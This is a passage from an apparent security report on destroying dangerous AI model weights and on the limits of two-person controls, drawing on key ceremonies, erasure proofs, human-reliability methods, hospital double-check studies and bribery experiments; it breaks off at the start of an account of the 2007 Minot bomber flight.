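**Step 4.** This step cannot be undone, so both people first reread the order and check that the company's lawyer has confirmed that no duty to keep evidence applies. They also look up everything that the master key protects. If it also protects another model, erasing it would destroy that model too, so the operator must first move the other model's data key to a new master key.

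In the before-and-after test, a failed decryption may only mean that someone unplugged a cable, so the operator should also decrypt a harmless test file encrypted under a different key. If the test file opens and the model does not, the key service is working and no longer has the model's key.

The operator should wipe all five cards. If one or two are lost, the process can continue and the witness records the loss. If three are missing, whoever has them could rebuild the key, so the company has to find out where they are before treating the encrypted copies as gone.

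After step 4 a problem can no longer save the model. Stopping then means locking up the remaining drives until someone finds the cause.

**Steps 5 and 6.** The drives now contain only encrypted data, so a specialist who searched them for readable weights would find none even if the sanitize command had done nothing. The specialist therefore has to search for blocks of the encrypted file that the witness recorded beforehand. This requires removing the chips and reading them directly, as Wei's team did, because a search through the drive's normal connection misses the spare flash.

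Chandramouli and Hibbard ask for this kind of sampling only if an organization requires it. They distinguish verification, which means checking that the tool finished properly, from validation, which means deciding whether the data is out of reach. For dangerous weights, the extra test is worth doing, at least the first time a company uses a given type of drive.

A small random sample can easily miss a fault. If three of the 24 drives kept their data, testing five at random would have only a 52% chance of catching at least one. Testing 12 would raise that to 89%. Drives of the same model and software version tend to fail in the same way, so the witness should pick at least one drive of each combination and then add some at random. If the test finds old data, the remaining drives should go to a furnace rather than a disintegrator, and the company should recall any drives of that type that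 it has erased and reused.

**Steps 7 and 8.** An approved disintegrator could destroy all 24 drives in about 15 minutes. A machine can jam up to three times an hour and still pass NSA's tests. A jam is the easiest moment to pocket a chip, because the operator has to open the machine, so the witness stays until the operator has cleared the jam and fed the pieces back in. NSA also tells staff to destroy devices in bulk where they can and to mix the debris, which makes it harder to reassemble any one drive.

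Nobody signs until the last particle is in the bin. A witness who missed a step should record that and sign only for the steps they saw.

### The destruction record

Each drive needs its own entry. Chandramouli and Hibbard list the manufacturer, model, serial number, media type, method, tool and version, how someone checked the result, and where the remains went. They also include the checker's name, position, contact details and signature, with the date and place. The NIST control reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Review, Approve, Track, Document, and Verify* adds who approved and who performed the destruction, what files the device held, and the time of each action.

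A record for weights needs a few more fields:

- the fingerprint of the weights and the number of the destruction order
- the identifier of the master key, the serial numbers of both modules and the fate of each share
- the results of the decryption tests and the recovery test
- every stop, what caused it and who allowed the process to restart

The company should also keep a set of questions, with the exact probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word, to help it recognize a copy that turns up later. Unlike the fingerprint, this record could identify a copy that had been compressed or lightly altered. A few thousand answers would not let anyone rebuild the weights.

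Operators should not be able to edit the record afterwards. A one-way log like the one described earlier would work, with a second copy held outside the team that destroyed the weights.

### How ICANN handles the internet's root key

The best public model for such a procedure comes from ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names and addresses. ICANN manages the key at the top of DNSSEC, the system that lets computers check that the address they receive for a website is genuine. About four times a year, it holds a ceremony to use this key, alternating between sites in California and Virginia.

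Hardware security modules hold the key at both sites. Each site normally has seven crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community who do not work for ICANN. Three of the seven must attend, because a module needs three of their smart cards to operate. The cards are kept in a safe, inside locked boxes whose keys the officers hold, and the modules are kept in another safe.

At an ICANN key ceremony, an administrator follows a published script line by line. An internal witness writes down the time of each step and records any departure from the script as an exception. Before anyone opens the tamper-evident bags that hold the equipment, the participants compare the numbers on the bags with those from the previous ceremony. ICANN streams the ceremony, publishes the records and invites outside auditors.

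ICANN has destroyed keys and equipment under the same kind of script. After replacing the first root key in 2018, it deleted the old one from the modules at both sites in separate ceremonies. When it retires a module, it erases the keys and then physically destroys the device, so that the keys are not exposed if one method fails.

A developer can copy most of this at little cost, including the script, the timed entries, the numbered bags and the written exceptions. Outside participants would be especially useful, since an employee may find it hard to stop a destruction that the chief executive wants completed. A public livestream is less suitable because it could reveal the layout of a secure room, but an outside auditor could watch a recording instead.

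The two cases differ most in where the secret has been. ICANN's key was created in a module and has stayed inside such modules or in encrypted backups, so ICANN knows where to look for copies. Model weights have usually existed in readable form on hundreds of machines before anyone plans a ceremony to destroy them.

### How the military destroys cipher keys

Armed forces destroy far more keys than ICANN does. Under US rules, two people with security clearances destroy keying material, normally within 12 hours of its expiry, and both sign the record. The deadline is short because an enemy who has recorded encrypted messages can still read them with an old key. Each item has a title, an edition and a register number, so the pair can check it against the record.

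Smart cards that hold key shares fit this practice almost exactly. A developer could number them, issue them against a signature and have two people destroy them together. Drives that hold weights fit less well. A soldier signs for each numbered item of key material, but an engineer who receives one copy of the weights can make more without signing for them.

NSA's 2019 policy also sets separate destruction rules for drives that have held cipher keys. If nobody knows whether a drive has held any, staff must use whichever method is more destructive. A developer should likewise treat an unidentified drive from a training cluster as if it had held readable weights.

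### What a witness can know

A careful witness who has only a drive's serial number can confirm that the drive was shredded, but not that it ever held the weights. An operator who wanted to keep a copy could put the right label on an empty drive, and the shredding would look the same. The fingerprint check in step 3 confirms that the drive holds the weights, provided the witness trusts the machine that computes the fingerprint. The witness should therefore bring that machine, or at least verify its attestation without the operator's help.

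No check made on the day of destruction can rule out an earlier copy. If someone cloned a drive the week before, the clone would have the same fingerprint as the original and would survive its destruction. The master key has the same problem, because a wiped card looks the same whether or not its owner photographed the contents earlier. Evidence about earlier copies has to come from the approval log, the network records and the limits on outgoing data, all of which have to be in place before anyone wants to copy the weights.

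Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that destruction certificates have a similar limit if an organization loses track of devices before they reach the shredder. NIST's method depends on the organization having already found all its data, and the guide does not cover that search.

More witnesses would not help much, since even ten people watching the same 24 drives would not know about a 25th. The company would do better to have the extra people search for copies.

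### Proving that a device has erased its memory

Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to check erasure without watching the hardware or trusting the software on it. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), they wanted to clear malicious software from small devices such as wireless sensors before installing a new program. Their idea was to fill the device's memory so completely that nothing old could remain. The protocol has five steps:

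1. The checker cuts the device off from every other computer.
2. The checker sends random data, exactly as much as the device can store.
3. The device writes the data into memory, which leaves no room for anything else.
4. The device uses the last part of the data as a key to compute a short code from all of it, and sends back the code.
5. The checker computes the same code and compares the two.

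The device has to receive the key last, because if it had the key at the start, it could compute the code as the data arrived and throw each piece away without ever filling its memory.

A simpler version, in which the device sends all the data back, shows why cheating fails. Suppose the memory holds *s* bits and the device secretly keeps *r* bits of old data. That leaves *s* − *r* bits for the random data, so the memory can be in at most 2^(*s*−*r*) states. The checker could have sent any of 2^*s* strings, so the device can return the right one with a probability of at most 2^(*s*−*r*) ÷ 2^*s*, or 2^(−*r*). Keeping just 100 bits would cut its chance of passing to less than one in 10³⁰. Returning a short code instead reduces traffic, but the chance of passing is then at least the chance of guessing the code, which is negligible for 128 bits.

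The argument depends on the checker knowing how much memory the device has. This is the weak point with flash drives, since a drive with 1,024 GB of flash and 900 GB of usable space could store all the random data and keep 124 GB of something else. The argument also depends on the isolation in step 1, because a device with a network connection could pass the random data to another computer and have it compute the answer.

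An ordinary server can run a similar test on an 8-terabyte drive. The witness's computer generates random-looking data from a secret seed, fills the drive with it, and later checks randomly chosen blocks. Writing the data takes a little over an hour at 2 gigabytes per second. If the drive still held a half-terabyte compressed model in its usable space, one block in 16 would be wrong, and the chance of passing 100 random checks would be (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%. The checks don't cover the drive's spare flash.

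Sending terabytes of random data to a large system is slow. Later protocols, including one in Nikolaos Karvelas and Aggelos Kiayias's *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2014), send much less data and make the device do a calculation that needs most of its memory, which takes more computing time.

Proof of erasure suits the memory on AI chips better than drives, because a chip's memory has a known size and no large hidden reserve. Where staff can turn the machine off, leaving it without power for an hour is a simpler way to erase that memory. A proof is more useful when the checker cannot visit, for example when a developer wants evidence that a cloud host has cleared a machine before giving it to another customer. Someone on site would still have to guarantee that the machine is isolated.

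### What attestation can add

A witness cannot tell whether other copies of a key exist, but attestation can help. Suppose a hardware module created the master key itself and its software has no command to export one. The module can sign a statement of these facts when it creates the key, and another statement when it erases the key. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then conclude that no other copy existed. The backup shares in the example above would rule out this conclusion, because they came from a key that had left the module in pieces. A company that wants the stronger evidence has to either accept that a broken module could lock it out for good or keep its backups in other modules of the same kind.

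The same approach could narrow the search for readable weights. If the key service released data keys only to attested machines running software that could not write the weights anywhere else, its log would list every place where readable weights had existed. Thiergart and colleagues describe AI chips that would make this possible. The chip would receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally, and encrypt everything again before the rest of the machine could reach it. They note that chip makers need years to develop such features, so a developer has to ask for them long before it has a model to destroy.

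Even then, the evidence covers only the period after the controls began. If a model was trained on ordinary machines, its weights existed in readable form outside the system, and no later attestation can account for that time.

Much of the research on verifying deletion in AI addresses a different problem, machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data while keeping the model. A successful unlearning test shows that one version of a model no longer reflects the data, but not how many copies of the earlier version exist. A copy on a disconnected drive cannot be tested.

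## How much protection a second person adds

An approver tends to miss the same mistakes that an engineer makes, because the two often read the same unclear procedure, look at the same screen and expect the same result. Suppose an engineer makes a mistake in 1 of every 100 requests to copy weights, and an approver misses 1 mistake in 10. If their lapses were unrelated, 1 request in 1,000 would go through with a mistake. Shared causes of error tend to make the rate higher than that.

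The multiplication also applies only to honest mistakes, not to disguised thefts or collusion. Researchers have measured honest mistakes in hospitals and factories and studied collusion in laboratory games, but there is little direct evidence on how often a second person stops a lone thief.

### The dependence formulas

Nuclear safety analysts met the same problem when they estimated how often human error would disable a plant's safety equipment. Swain and Guttmann set out a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980 draft; final edition 1983). In one of their examples, an operator has to reopen two neighboring valves after maintenance and forgets a valve 1 time in 100. The chance that both stay shut is 1 in 10,000 if the two errors are independent, but 1 in 100 if an operator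 who forgets one valve always forgets the other.

THERP has five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the checker's basic error rate, the chance of missing a mistake when the first person's work doesn't influence the check. The last two columns use the figures from the opening example.

| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses a mistake | With N = 0.1 | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
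| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.00145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0023 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.0055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

With no dependence between the two people, the checker cuts failures by a factor of ten. At high dependence it cuts them by less than half, and at complete dependence it does not reduce them at all.

All five formulas have the form d + (1 − d)N, where d, the degree of dependence, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read this is that the checker automatically repeats the first person's mistake with probability d, and otherwise misses it at the usual rate N. The overall miss rate therefore can't fall below d, however careful the checker is. If N fell from 0.1 to 0.01, failures per 10,000 requests would drop from 10 to 1 with no dependence, but only from 55 to about 50 at high dependence. A company with a highly dependent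 checker therefore gains far more from making the check independent than from finding a more careful person.

Swain and Guttmann expected dependence to rise when two actions are close together in time or space, and when the two people have similar training, status and responsibilities. An approver on the engineer's own team who reads the engineer's ticket a minute later meets most of these conditions, while a security engineer who works from separate records meets few.

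The values of d are guesses. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that much of their handbook reflected their own judgment, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than forty years without any documented basis for the values. Yang and Park made first estimates using data from students who started up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of steps, d ranged from about 20% to 100%, always above THERP's moderate level. But the estimates are based on very few failures. For the pair with the lowest estimate, five of 15 students failed the earlier step, and one of those five also failed the later step. A second double failure would have doubled the estimate. All eight pairs also include at least one double failure, so pairs that might have shown no dependence are missing.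 And because each student performed both steps, the results describe successive mistakes by one person, not how often a checker misses someone else's mistake.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since developed a different model, which analyzes how a first failure changes the situation people face when they take the next action. This approach suits AI weights well, because the most useful question about an approval is which parts of the engineer's mistake the approver will repeat.

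### How often checkers miss things

The checker's basic error rate is uncertain too. Swain and Guttmann estimated it at 0.1, with a range from 0.05 to 0.5, for ordinary checking with a written checklist, 0.2 for checking without written material, and 0.01 for a checker who takes a separate measurement. They had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who had found from 30% to 90% of defects.

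They also told analysts to assume high dependence when one person reads out and checks the steps that the other carries out. Many two-person procedures work this way, including destroying the drives on a list if the witness only follows along.

Extra checkers catch fewer errors than one would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates. In one factory experiment that Swain and Guttmann describe, the first inspection found 45% of the defects and each of the next two found about another 15%, for totals of about 60% after two rounds and 75% after three. Independent inspectors of equal skill would have found 70% and 83%. Inspections after the sixth round found essentially nothing. These inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge. Swain and Guttmann expected later checkers in a real plant to try less hard, and recommended giving no credit for more than two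 checkers on a routine task.

In their best example, from an assembly plant, an inspector had to look up the correct torque for a bolt and then watch the assembler apply it. In theory, this check should have caught 90% of mistakes. But they saw the inspector ask the assembler what the torque was supposed to be. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector instead of the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine, so neither of them had checked the torque.

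An approver who takes the correct destination from the engineer's own message is doing what that inspector did. A better procedure is to look up the destination in the project plan and write it down before opening the request, then compare the two. This takes about a minute longer and removes one way for the engineer's mistake to reach the approver.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals provide the most direct evidence on honest mistakes, because many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers on nine wards of a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and noted how the nurses carried out each check. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the medical records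 to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses completed one for more than 93% of these, which would look good in an audit, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In almost all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose they had calculated. Westbrook's team calls these checks "primed".

Where policy required a double-check, doing one made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. A modest benefit is still possible, particularly since only 231 of these doses had no check or an incomplete one, a small group for comparison. The study also cannot show whether independent checks work, because so few of the checks were independent.

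The results were better when double-checking was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may well pay closer attention to a check they request because something seems odd. But nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general, and an observational study cannot separate the two explanations.

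An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018), found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. If the first nurse was equally reliable in both arrangements, the second nurse missed about 71% of the first's mistakes. With a basic error rate of 0.1, that implies a d of about 0.68, between THERP's high and complete levels.

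*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies of very uneven quality. Ten were observational, two were randomized trials on wards, and one was a randomized trial in a simulation. The review concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that two nurses make fewer errors than one, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, which itself reports a 30% lower risk of missed doses among double-checked prescriptions. A 2025 review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration*, says Koyama's team found double-checking ineffective. This overstates the finding, because most of the studies that compared one nurse with two did not establish whether the second nurse had checked independently.

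Simulations help explain why a check can fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors happened before the nurses' double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it. Resuscitation is a hard test of double-checking because everyone is hurrying.

A record of a check reveals little about how the second person did it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, points out that a completed form does not mean the second nurse checked independently or thought about the answer. Similarly, an approval log can prove that a second person clicked "approve" but not how that person reached the decision.

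These results apply fairly well to honest mistakes with weights, because an approver, like a second nurse, checks work that a colleague has already prepared. A copy request is simpler than a dose, though, and software can display exactly what the command will do. The time spent on checks also matters much less. Each check in Westbrook's study took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, which is a heavy burden on a ward. A developer that makes 50 copies a year would spend little more than five hours on checks of that length, so it can easily make every one independent.

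### One dishonest employee

A dishonest engineer makes a bad request on purpose, so the 1-in-100 error rate no longer matters. An engineer with the right access would succeed every time without a second person, but when someone else must approve the request, the engineer succeeds only if the approver doesn't notice that it is bad. Even an approver who missed 55% of bad requests would stop nearly half the thefts that one person could carry out alone.

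THERP's figures are probably too optimistic here, because its formulas describe accidental errors, while a thief designs the request to pass. The thief will put a plausible project in the description, choose a busy afternoon and imitate requests the approver has passed before. An approver who relies entirely on the description is trusting the thief's account, just as Bybit's three signers trusted the altered web page. An approver who sees the true destination and compares it with a separate list is much harder to fool.

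Tests with planted errors come closer to this situation than ordinary hospital data do. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 hospital simulation, 60% of staff noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the medical record, and 55% noticed that the drug or its strength was wrong. When staff had to double-check a dose, they completed a median of one of the seven items in the check. These errors were planted to teach staff, and a thief would hide the problem better, but an approver has fewer things to look at.

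If approvers catch 60% of disguised requests, a thief who can revise a refused request and send it to another approver has a 78% chance of success within three attempts. If the first refusal leads to an investigation, the thief gets only one attempt, with a 40% chance of success. Approvers therefore need to report a suspicious request as well as refuse it, even when the engineer offers an innocent explanation.

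An approver is more likely to miss a theft because thefts are rare. In the factory studies that Swain and Guttmann reviewed, inspectors tended to find a smaller share of defects when 1% or fewer of the items were defective. Thefts of weights will be far rarer than that, and an approver could go a whole career without seeing one.

None of these studies measured deterrence, which may be the main benefit of a second person. Fear of getting caught does not prevent nurses' honest mistakes, but a 60% risk of exposure, or even 20%, may be enough to deter a would-be thief. The hospital evidence may therefore understate, by an unknown amount, how much protection a second person adds against a lone insider.

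### Two people who could share a bribe

Anti-corruption bodies recommend dual control, which they call the "four-eyes principle". They reason that two officials are harder to bribe than one because either can refuse. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich.

One participant played a briber, who could send an official up to 12 units of money, each worth 5 cents. The experimenter tripled whatever the briber sent. An official who accepted the money then chose whether to return the favor. Returning it cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16, and took 24 away from other participants or from a donation to the charity Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

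In half the sessions, two officials had to agree. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. Without an agreement, the honest choice stood, so either official could block the deal.

Lone officials completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs did so 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials had each decided independently at the lone officials' rate, they would have completed about 6%. Larger bribes do not explain the difference, because bribers sent pairs only slightly more than lone officials in the full-bribe version, an average of 3.6 units against 3.2. According to Schikora, the officials' messages showed that arguments about profit crowded out concern for the people who would lose. Pairs also seem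 to have understood better than individuals that returning favors would keep the bribes coming.

The difference between 25% and 47% comes from 24 groups with one official and 16 groups with two, so its exact size is uncertain. The stakes were tiny and no official could report the other, whereas a custodian of model weights can report an illegal offer to the security team and risks prison by accepting it. The experiment still undermines the assumption that two vetoes make corruption much rarer, especially if the same two people work together repeatedly and can discuss an offer, but it doesn't show that two custodians are easier to corrupt than one.

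In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side instead. In a game played once, two bribers behaved no differently from one. In a repeated game, pairs paid fewer bribes. These results are less relevant to weights, since custodians are in the position of the officials being offered the bribe.

In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, Horten counts three such experiments, of which two found more corruption with the four-eyes principle and one found less. The paper studies the role of communication, which a company can influence even though it cannot stop colleagues from talking. If the system assigns an approver only after the engineer files the request, the two have little time to strike a deal, whereas Schikora's pairs had ten rounds to do so.

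These experiments are evidence only about collusion. The officials knew what they were agreeing to, so the experiments didn't test whether a second person notices a mistake or a disguised theft.

### When more people weaken security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make a site less secure. He gave three reasons: common-mode errors, social shirking and overcompensation.

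A common-mode error is a single cause that defeats several safeguards at once. Ten guards who all rely on one radio channel fail together if someone jams it. A new guard can also be such a cause, because he knows the site and might be working for the attackers. For weights, this insider risk arises mainly when a company adds approvers without raising the number of approvals required, as the quorum figures showed.

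Social shirking means that people do less when they think others will do the work. Suppose a single approver reads every request carefully and misses 10% of the bad ones. The company adds a second approver, and each now reads only half the requests carefully and approves the rest without looking. Each would miss 55% of the bad requests. Even if their lapses were independent, about 30% would get past both, three times as many as the single approver missed. To do better than the single approver, each would have to read more than about three quarters of the requests carefully. One remedy is to give the two people different tasks, with one confirming the destination and the other confirming the need, so that neither can assume the other has already done the job.

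Overcompensation means taking more risks because the safeguards seem strong. An engineer might prepare requests carelessly because someone else will check them. Swain and Guttmann considered this objection 24 years before Sagan and rejected it for nuclear plants. They argued that adding a checker would do harm only if the first person's errors increased by more than the checker caught, and they knew of no such case. In the opening example, with high dependence, the engineer's error rate would have to rise from 1% to more than 1.8% for the checker to leave the company worse off. With an independent checker, it would have to exceed 10%. Their argument is therefore convincing when the checker is independent but weaker otherwise, since a rise from 1% to 2% could easily go unnoticed. A company can also overcompensate, for example by keeping more copies of a dangerous model because two people guard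 each one.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes a computer simulation of adding guards to a simple security system. It reports that the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but its results depend on assumptions about how guards behave, not on observations of real guards.

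In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied to Sagan, adding that a larger force could weaken the guards' sense of being valued members of a team. He cited interviews suggesting that effects of this kind had occurred at some US commercial plants after 2001. But he argued, and Sagan accepted, that this is a reason to think carefully about the size of a guard force and does not rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards.

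Sagan's argument applies to all three threats, though unequally. Shirking and overcompensation mostly let more honest mistakes and disguised thefts get past the approvers, while a larger pool mostly makes it easier to find an accomplice. The argument is a stronger objection to adding a fifth or sixth approver than to adding a second, because the second prevents anyone from taking the weights without involving someone else, and no later approver adds as much protection.

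## What time pressure and staff shortage do to the controls

A second person protects the weights only while they keep checking, and the check is the easiest part of the job to drop. An approver who stops reading requests causes no immediate problem. Copies arrive sooner, the log still has two names, and the company may continue this way for years before a bad request comes through.

### Seven shortcuts and their traces

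People who are short of time or colleagues tend to weaken a two-person rule in similar ways. The table lists seven shortcuts, roughly from mild to serious. The order is a judgment, because no study has followed one control through all seven.

| Shortcut | Trace in the records | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approving without reading | Approvals within seconds, almost no refusals | The two discussed the request beforehand |
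| Signing before or after the event | Identical times for both signatures, or times outside the work itself | The form records both signatures when someone closes it |
| Sharing a login | An account active while its owner is off shift | The owner was working from home |
| Using the same pair every time | One pair on most requests | The pool is very small |
| Standing exceptions | The same permission renewed again and again with the same reason | An old system really cannot comply |
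| Routine emergency access | Several uses a month, with late reviews | A run of real outages |
| One person filling two roles | One employee behind both accounts, or named as both operator and witness | Nobody updated the records after a job change |

A pair's share of the requests is hard to interpret without knowing what share random assignment would give it. Five custodians can form ten pairs, so each pair would get about 10% of the requests, and a pair with 60% stands out. With only three custodians, there are three possible pairs, and about a third of the requests for each is normal.

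Double-checks in hospital pharmacies fail either because staff omit them or because staff do them and miss the error, according to ISMP Canada, a medication safety institute. An auditor can spot an omitted check by its missing signature, but has to rely on details such as timing to find checks that were signed without really being done.

The recorded time of a disposal can also mislead. Lichtner, Prgomet and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic dispensing cabinets and governance of controlled drugs*, examined 2,632 removals of controlled drugs from a locked cabinet in a children's intensive care unit in Sydney. Nurses recorded discarding a leftover amount for 64% of them, and in 81% of those cases they recorded it at the moment they took the drug out. The log doesn't show whether a nurse had measured the dose and discarded the rest on the spot or had signed for a disposal that had not happened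 yet. The researchers also saw a nurse get into the cabinet under the login of a colleague who had not closed the previous session, so the log named the wrong person.

Late entries look more suspicious because a delay gives a thief time to swap or tamper with the drug. Knight, May and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, trained software on signs such as disposals more than four hours after removal. It flagged 22 nurses known to have stolen drugs, a median of 74 days before their hospitals caught them. However, in its first dataset the software also wrongly flagged about 4% of low-risk transactions. If that rate held in the larger test, an honest nurse would set off a false alarm about once in every 24 transactions, and an early alert on a thief could easily be luck. Two of the researchers also worked for the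 company that sells the software. A developer should use signs like these to decide whom to ask about an approval, not as proof of wrongdoing.

### How much haste adds to the error rate

Nuclear safety analysts estimate the effect of haste with SPAR-H, a method developed for the US nuclear regulator. The analyst starts with a basic error rate and multiplies it by factors for eight conditions, including available time, stress and complexity. An unofficial summary, *SPAR-H*, gives basic rates of 1 in 100 for working out what is happening and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known step. The method multiplies either rate by 10 if the time is barely enough, and by 2 if stress is high. It treats failure as certain if there is too little time to do the task, and cuts the rate to a tenth or less if there is plenty of extra time.

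An approver has to work out what is going on to decide whether a copy request is sound, so a calm approver would miss 1 bad request in 100. An approver with barely enough time would miss 1 in 10, and one who is also under high stress would miss 1 in 5.

Haste affects both people. Suppose the engineer makes a mistake in 1 of every 100 requests when calm and 1 of every 10 when rushed, and the approver misses mistakes at the same rates. If the two work independently, haste raises the share of requests that go through with a mistake from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Under the NRC's guide to the method, the analyst then adjusts for dependence between the two people. Haste may do the most harm by increasing this dependence, because a rushed approver is tempted to take the destination from the engineer's message instead of looking it up. With high dependence, the rushed approver misses 55% of the mistakes,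 and about 1 request in 18 goes through with a mistake.

These figures are rough. Boring and Blackman, of the Idaho National Laboratory, wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* because the method's documents did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. It is reasonable to believe that haste raises the error rate, but less reasonable to believe that it does so by a factor of exactly ten.

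### Watching a colleague throw away opioids

When a patient needs only half a vial of fentanyl, someone has to discard the rest, and hospitals commonly require a second staff member to watch. This is probably the closest everyday match to witnessed destruction of weights, because in both cases an insider may want to keep the material, and the main evidence that it was destroyed is a signature.

Cu, Heintz and colleagues (2026) watched 55 disposals at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco for *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals*. The person discarding the drug showed the witness both the syringe's label and the amount left in it in 42% of cases, and neither in 38%. A witness who sees neither can confirm only that a colleague discarded some liquid. The person discarding the drug also typed the record alone in 80% of cases.

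In a staff survey with 28 replies, the median estimate was that colleagues read the label in 78% of disposals, while the observers saw someone show the label in 53%. The comparison is imperfect, since a witness can read a label that nobody holds up. On the other hand, the staff knew they were being watched and may have taken more care than usual. Some of the researchers have a financial interest in monitoring technology that might replace human witnesses.

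Nobody knows how often witnesses sign without watching at all. Cu's team recorded what people showed but not where the witness was looking. Pharmacy Times (2002) describes nurses who steal drugs, skip the witness, and later ask colleagues on the shift to sign, saying they were too busy to get a signature at the time. The article gives no count. The excuse works because nurses on a busy ward often are too busy to get a signature.

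**Finding a witness.** About half of the witnesses in Cu's study were caring for a patient when a colleague asked for them. The wait averaged 32 seconds, but the longest was almost nine minutes. Such a control works smoothly on most days, and the pressure to skip it comes mostly in the few cases when nobody is free.

Parikh, Scorsese and colleagues (2024), in *Pyxis Proximity Improves Narcotic Waste Compliance Among Anesthesia Personnel*, surveyed 78 anesthesia staff at a hospital on Long Island, where witnesses were hardest to find at night and on weekends. The hospital then put a second drug cabinet in the recovery room, where more colleagues were around. Staff said that finding a witness now took about five minutes, instead of five to 15. They also reported carrying leftover drugs for less time and being less likely to save up disposals for the end of the shift. People who had not used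 the new cabinet reported little of this benefit, which suggests that the cabinet caused the improvement, although all of these findings rely on staff members' memories.

The trainee doctors in the same survey chose their own second person, and all 33 said it was another trainee most of the time or always. Trainees can find each other easily, but they also share a workload and may be reluctant to slow a friend down.

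There is little evidence on staffing itself. Francis, de Vries and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling hidden connections*, argue that trust and understaffing make witnesses less careful, but did not measure this. They found that 43 of the 59 staff they mapped in one Toronto emergency department took part in all 15 tasks vulnerable to theft, from handling orders to witnessing and recording disposals. With so much overlap, one person can easily end up in two roles.

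*The Prevalence and Determinants of Controlled Substance Discrepancies* (Anyanwu and Egwim, 2016) reports 2,468 mismatches between recorded and actual drug stocks in 367,799 transactions at a Houston trauma hospital. The night shift had the fewest mismatches and the morning shift the most. This seems to conflict with the other evidence, but the paper does not give the number of transactions or staff on each shift, and the mornings were probably busier.

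*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reviews 14 studies in which nurses skipped checks for reasons including the lack of a second nurse, heavy workload and time pressure. Some nurses skip a check deliberately when they think the risk is low or trust the colleague who prepared the dose.

A shortcut can also take more time than it saves. Hertig, Louden and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Pharmacy Costs of Intravenous Push Controlled Substance Waste in Hospital-Based Areas*, timed reviews of 333 incomplete drug records at a Florida hospital group. Working out what had happened took 6 minutes 43 seconds on average, nearly eight times the 52 seconds that Cu's staff spent at the cabinet. Some of the gaps arose because departments kept their records in other systems, not because staff were careless.

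The hospital figures are a warning about what a witness to the destruction of model weights gets to see. They are a poor guide to how often that witness will fail, because hospital staff discard drugs many times a day, while a developer may destroy a model a few times a year and can free the witness from other work.

### Reviewing code too fast

Approving a change to access rules is more like reviewing code. *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Jason Cohen, 2006) describes a study at Cisco in which reviewers checked 3.2 million lines of code in about 2,500 reviews. Of the reviews that went faster than 450 lines an hour, 87% found fewer defects per line than average. However, Cohen's company sold code review software, and reviewers may have gone faster through code that had fewer defects. At Mozilla, Kononenko and colleagues (2015) linked reviewers' workload to the quality of their reviews.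 Both studies concern accidental bugs, so they don't measure how often reviewers catch malicious changes.

### The flight from Minot in 2007

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without authorization. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) gives the official account.

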